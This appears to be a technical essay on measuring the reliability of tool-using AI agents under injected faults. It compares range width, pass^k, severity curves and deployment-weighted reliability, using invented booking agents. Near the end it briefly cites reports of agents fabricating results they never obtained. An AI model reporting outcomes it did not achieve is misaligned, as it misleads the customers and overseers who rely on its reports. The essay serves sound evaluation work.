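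Keeping the bookings separate matters because the same average failure rate can produce different completion rates. Suppose 10% of calls time out on average. The booking agent from the earlier table completes 90% of bookings if every booking has a 10% timeout rate, but only 83% if two thirds of bookings have no timeouts and one third have a 30% rate.

Some faults, such as stale prices and missing flights, leave no error in the log. The developer could roughly estimate how often they occur by comparing a random sample of replies with the airline's own records. Even if a sample of 300 contained no mistakes, the true rate could still be 1%.

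## Where the three measures disagree and which to use

A severity curve estimates s(λ), and a log of real faults gives a rough estimate of q(λ). Reliability needs both:

R = ∫ s(λ) q(λ) dλ

Range width gives only the severity at which s(λ) falls to the success threshold t, and testers usually measure pass^k only at severity zero. Each measure leaves out something that reliability depends on, so they can rank the same agents differently.

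### What a mastered range guarantees

Let Q be the share of use that falls inside the mastered range. If the agent succeeds with probability at least t at every severity in the range, this share contributes at least tQ to the integral. The remaining use can't contribute less than zero, so

R ≥ tQ

R is also at most Q + t(1 − Q), provided that the range stopped growing because the agent failed the test and that worse faults never help. Success inside the range can't exceed 1, and under those conditions success outside it is below t.

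With t = 0.8 and all use inside the range, these limits are 0.8 and 1. An agent that fails one booking in five can have the same range as an agent that fails one in a thousand, so width alone doesn't distinguish them. A stricter threshold narrows the gap between the limits but leaves many agents with no range. At t = 0.99, the booking agent from the earlier table has no mastered range, because it completes only 95% of its bookings when nothing times out.

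At t = 0.8, that agent mastered timeout rates up to 20%. On the steady website, 98% of bookings fall inside this range, so the limits on the agent's reliability are 78.4% and 99.6%, and its actual reliability is 92.1%. On the overloaded website, 70% of bookings fall inside, so the limits are 56% and 94%, and its actual reliability is 79%. Limits this far apart would rarely be enough to decide whether to use the agent.

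Developers often train with success thresholds that are too low for customers to accept. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni and colleagues required success in only 50% of training episodes in all their main experiments. That threshold worked well for training, but it guarantees success only half the time, however wide the distribution grows.

### Two agents that trade places

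The next two agents are also invented, and are different from the Agents A and B whose log widths tied. They face one kind of fault, and the fault rate is the share of tool calls that fail. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time up to a fault rate of 0.40, and 30% of the time above it. Agent B succeeds 99% of the time up to a fault rate of 0.15, and 50% of the time above it.

On a quiet site, 5% of bookings happen at a fault rate of 0.30 and the rest at a rate near zero. On a busy site, 60% happen at 0.30. Agent B's reliability on the quiet site is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.966.

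| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered range at t = 0.8 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.15 |
| pass^8 without faults | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Average success from 0 to 0.50 | 78% | 65% |
| Accuracy at 0.20 divided by accuracy without faults | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Reliability on the quiet site | 0.90 | 0.966 |
| Reliability on the busy site | 0.90 | 0.696 |

The pass^8 figures assume independent runs and equally hard tasks. Agent A's range is 2.7 times as wide as B's, yet A fails almost three times as often as B on the quiet site. Anyone choosing by pass^8 would pick B, even though it is much worse than A on the busy site.

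The lower limit tQ also ranks the agents wrongly on the quiet site. It is 0.80 for A, because all of the site's use falls inside A's range, and 0.76 for B.

Average success over the severity curve favours A because it gives every fault rate the same weight. 70% of the scale from 0 to 0.50 lies beyond B's range, but only 5% of the quiet site's bookings occur at those fault rates. Gupta's "surface volume", which was 0.900 for the ReAct agent and 0.875 for Reflexion, also weights all fault levels equally by definition.

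If p is the share of bookings at a fault rate of 0.30, Agent B's reliability is 0.99 − 0.49p, which equals A's 0.90 when p is about 18%. To choose between them, the developer therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether p is above or below 18%, not an exact q(λ). If 10 of 200 logged bookings were at the high rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 2% to 9%, which is low enough to choose B. That interval assumes bookings are independent. Iannillo and colleagues model intermittent faults as arriving in bursts, and if real faults do too, 200 bookings from a single afternoon would be much weaker evidence than 200 spread over several weeks.

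Between fault-free tests and real use, A's success rate doesn't fall on either site, while B's falls by about 2 points on the quiet site and 29 on the busy one. No fixed discount fits both agents, so developers can't rely for both on Gupta's advice to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

The choice of threshold can also reverse the order of the widths.

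| Success threshold | Agent A's range | Agent B's range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 0.40 | every fault rate | B |
| 80% | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.15 | A |
| 95% | none | 0 to 0.15 | B |

Neither agent changes between the rows. A developer who wanted either agent to look more robust could find a threshold that made it so.

### Combinations that ADR hardly tests

The guarantee R ≥ tQ requires the agent to succeed with probability at least t at every point in its mastered range. ADR comes close to checking this when there is a single fault, but it checks a weaker condition when there are several, because each boundary test averages over random values of the other settings.

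With ten settings, the chance that the other nine all fall in the outermost tenth of their ranges is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. On a typical draw, only about one of the nine does. Even if all nine did, the agent's failure would be one score in a buffer of perhaps 240.

Passing ADR's boundary tests does not guarantee that an agent succeeds throughout the range. Suppose an agent faces timeouts, delays and truncated replies. It completes every booking except when all three are in the top third of their ranges, where it completes none. When ADR holds timeouts at the top of their range, the other two faults are both in their top thirds one time in nine. The agent therefore averages 89% and passes at t = 80%. It passes the other boundary tests too.

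If the three faults occurred independently and evenly over these ranges, the agent would complete 26 bookings in 27. But an overloaded server may well produce timeouts, long delays and cut-off replies together. If 30% of bookings happen under those conditions, the agent completes only 70% of bookings, even though every booking falls inside the ranges it supposedly mastered at 80%.

Passing ADR's boundary test does support a narrower claim. If worse faults never help the agent, its average success rate will be at least t wherever faults occur independently and are no more severe than an even spread over the ranges. Measuring success over the whole distribution, as Tiboni and colleagues do, does not solve the problem, because random draws from ten settings also almost never reach a combined extreme.

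The remedy takes few tests for tool faults, because their severity grows in only one direction from zero. The worst combination is therefore every fault at the edge of its range at once. If the agent still reaches t there, and worse faults never help it, it reaches t everywhere in the ranges. If it fails, the tester can shrink all the ranges by the same proportion until it passes, and report the smaller ranges as jointly mastered. In the example, this would cut each range by about a third. Robot settings such as friction can go wrong in both directions, so ten of them have 1,024 combinations of extremes to test.

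ADR's training record also doesn't show whether later versions of the agent still cope with milder conditions, because ADR moves a boundary outward when the current version passes and does not go back to check. Tiboni and colleagues saw some of their controllers get worse late in training, and they kept the snapshot with the best success rate over the full ranges instead of the last one.

### When width is the better guide

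The main argument for width is that it requires no estimate of q(λ). Before a booking agent goes into service, its developer has no log to count faults in. If the developer knows only that fault rates will stay below 0.40, Agent A is the safer choice, because it succeeds 90% of the time at any rate in that range, while Agent B might succeed only half the time.

Nuclear engineers assess earthquake risk in a similar way. To estimate how often an earthquake will damage a plant, they combine the probability of failure at each strength of shaking with how often the site shakes that hard. A company seeking approval for a standard reactor design has no site yet, so it lacks those frequencies. US regulators instead accept a margin analysis, which finds how much shaking the plant can take while engineers remain highly confident that it won't fail. This margin is comparable to a mastered range, but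 with a much stricter threshold than 80%.

Width also keeps rising after a fixed test stops distinguishing between agents. When Akkaya and colleagues tested their block-turning controllers in simulation, most soon reached the limit of 50 successes. The table gives median successes, which show the ceiling more clearly than the averages.

| Controller | ADR entropy (npd) | Median in simulation | Median on the robot |
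|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (Small) | −0.881 | 15 | 0.5 |
| ADR (Medium) | −0.135 | 50 | 2 |
| ADR (Large) | 0.126 | 50 | 11.5 |
| ADR (XL) | 0.305 | 50 | 12.5 |
| ADR (XXL) | 0.393 | 50 | 42 |

The simulated median could not separate the last four controllers, while entropy and the median on the robot both kept rising. Tests of tool-using agents can hit the same ceiling, as in Princeton's study, where many fault-robustness scores were perfect. A harder fixed test would help, but someone has to notice the ceiling and build the test, whereas ADR raises the difficulty automatically. Width also has a ceiling on some settings, since no more than 100% of calls can time out.

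The third argument, about conditions that nobody has measured, supports training on wide ranges but gives no reason to prefer width when scoring a finished agent. If wide ranges force an agent to learn to adjust, as Akkaya and colleagues think, it might also cope with faults that no tester thought of. But a tester can still score the agent by injecting an unfamiliar fault and counting the successes.

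### Stress margins and operational profiles

Engineers who test hardware have long separated the stress a product can survive from how reliably it works. In highly accelerated life testing (HALT), they raise the temperature and vibration, separately and together, until something breaks, then look for the cause and improve the design. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, warns that HALT results are not intended for assessing reliability, because the tests are too short, the stresses are too extreme, and many of the failures would be unlikely in normal operation. To check reliability, a contractor instead runs a number of units under normal conditions for a set time, which is called a reliability demonstration test.

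Some people have nevertheless tested a few units at one very high stress level and, if none failed, claimed to have shown a certain reliability in ordinary use. Thomas, in *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, points out that this claim depends on knowing how the probability of failure changes with stress, which the test does not measure. Inferring an agent's reliability from its range width has the same weakness, because it uses one point on the severity curve and assumes the rest.

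Accelerated life testing, despite the similar name, is a different method that does aim to estimate reliability. Engineers test at raised stress levels, fit a model that links stress to failure, and use it to predict failures under normal conditions. The National Research Council says trust in the prediction should depend on how well engineers have validated the model, and the method works best when a single type of stress causes most failures. Tool-using agents fit that condition poorly. If Agent A fails a tenth of its bookings because it omits payment details, a curve of success against timeouts won't explain those failures or help fix them.

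Agent developers also have less need to extrapolate. Hardware engineers raise the stress because failures under normal conditions can take years to appear, but a developer can run a booking agent a thousand times without injected faults in a day or so and measure its ordinary success rate directly.

The other half of the calculation, the deployment distribution q(λ), is an operational profile for faults. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and recommends allocating development effort to functions according to their use.

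Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine such a profile with robustness tests. They divide the possible inputs to a classifier into small cells, estimate the chance of an error in each cell, and weight it by how often inputs fall there:

probability of error = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (probability of error in cell i)

This is 1 − R, with cells in place of fault severities. In the paper's simplest example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The paper acknowledges that the method is hard to scale to realistic inputs. Covering a few fault severities takes far fewer cells, so the calculation is much more practical for a booking agent.

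Zhao and colleagues also show why robustness can't replace reliability. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, because no change to the picture alters its answer, but it is wrong about every picture that doesn't show a dog. They caution that the data used to estimate the profile may not represent real use, since developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each category. Fault tests can have the same bias. A tester who runs 200 bookings at each of four severities can estimate s(λ) well, but can't estimate q(λ) from those equal counts.

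### How a robustness score can mislead a field

A score called average certified radius shows what can happen when researchers compete on a measure that resembles width. It applies to image classifiers that use randomized smoothing. Such a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If a large enough share of the copies, p, gets that label, no alteration of the image smaller than the certified radius can change the answer. The radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The score averages the radius over all test images and counts wrong answers as zero.

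Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the score mostly rewards gains on images the classifier already handles well. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Which of two classifiers scores higher can also depend on how many noisy copies of each image the tester uses. Sun and colleagues compared a classifier that always gives the same label, and so is right on half of a balanced test set, with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The constant classifier scored higher with 50 copies per image, lower with 100, and higher again with 200.

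These flaws affected research. Ten of the papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed customized the classifier and claimed the best results so far, and seven of them based the claim on this score alone. Classifiers trained with the leading methods did worse on hard images than classifiers trained simply with noise. Sun and colleagues then set a record score on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, using tricks such as discarding the hard images during training. They recommend that researchers stop using the score and report the whole distribution of p over the test images.

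Nobody appears to have shown the same thing happening with ADR entropy, which few teams report, but the opportunities are similar. A developer under pressure to report a large width could loosen the threshold, widen the range of a fault that rarely occurs, or neglect the ordinary bookings that Agent A gets wrong one time in ten. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for any reliability score, including their own, can create a false sense of security. Publishing the severity curve, the equivalent of Sun and colleagues' remedy, would show any loss at low severities.

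### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Main measure | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a training run | Range width | Success without faults |
| Comparing finished agents | Severity curves | The share of heavy-fault use at which the agents tie |
| Approving deployment | Reliability under expected conditions | Repeated trials and a separate count of harmful failures |

**Tracking training.** Within one training run, the settings, units and thresholds stay the same, so a change in width reflects either a change in the agent or chance. The developer should still freeze the agent periodically and test it without faults. If width rises while success on these tests falls, training is making the agent better at rare bookings but worse at common ones.

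To compare finished agents, the developer should test them on the same tasks at the same fault levels. If one agent's curve is higher at every severity, that agent is more reliable on any site where those faults occur, and the developer doesn't need to estimate q(λ). If the curves cross, as they do for Agents A and B, the developer can calculate where the agents tie and check which side of that point the site is on. When many customers repeat the same requests, the developer should also compare pass^k.

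**Approving deployment.** This decision requires an estimate of R with an error margin. For Agent B on the quiet site, suppose the developer has 200 independent runs at a fault rate near zero, 200 at 0.30, and the log of 200 bookings. The estimate is then 96.6%, give or take about 2 points. Slightly more than half of the variance comes from the log, so collecting more log data would help at least as much as running more tests. A pilot with the real tools then serves the same purpose as the hardware engineers' demonstration test.

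How reliable an agent should be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. Agent A could reasonably suggest flights for a travel clerk to approve. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production, and repeat the tests as tools and data change.

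R counts every failure equally, although some are much worse than others. A booking agent that says it could not reach the airline has failed, but the customer can try elsewhere. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes a worse failure, in which an agent reports a specific result it never obtained. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. A developer should therefore set separate limits on false confirmations and duplicate payments, so that a high R can't offset these failures.

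Anyone who publishes a range width should report these details with it:

- the success thresholds, and what counted as a success
- the range for each fault in its own units, with faults that a retry can fix listed separately from those it can't
- the success rate without faults and at several fixed severities inside the range
- the success rate with every fault at its edge at the same time
- pass^k without faults and at one typical severity
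- the share of expected use that falls inside the range, and the source of that estimate
- the number of tasks and runs behind each figure

For Agent A, the entry would give a range of 0 to 0.40 at a threshold of 80% and, without faults, a success rate of 90% and a pass^8 of 0.43. For Agent B, it would give 0 to 0.15, 99% and 0.92. A company with steady tools could see from these figures that Agent B would suit it better, despite its narrower range.
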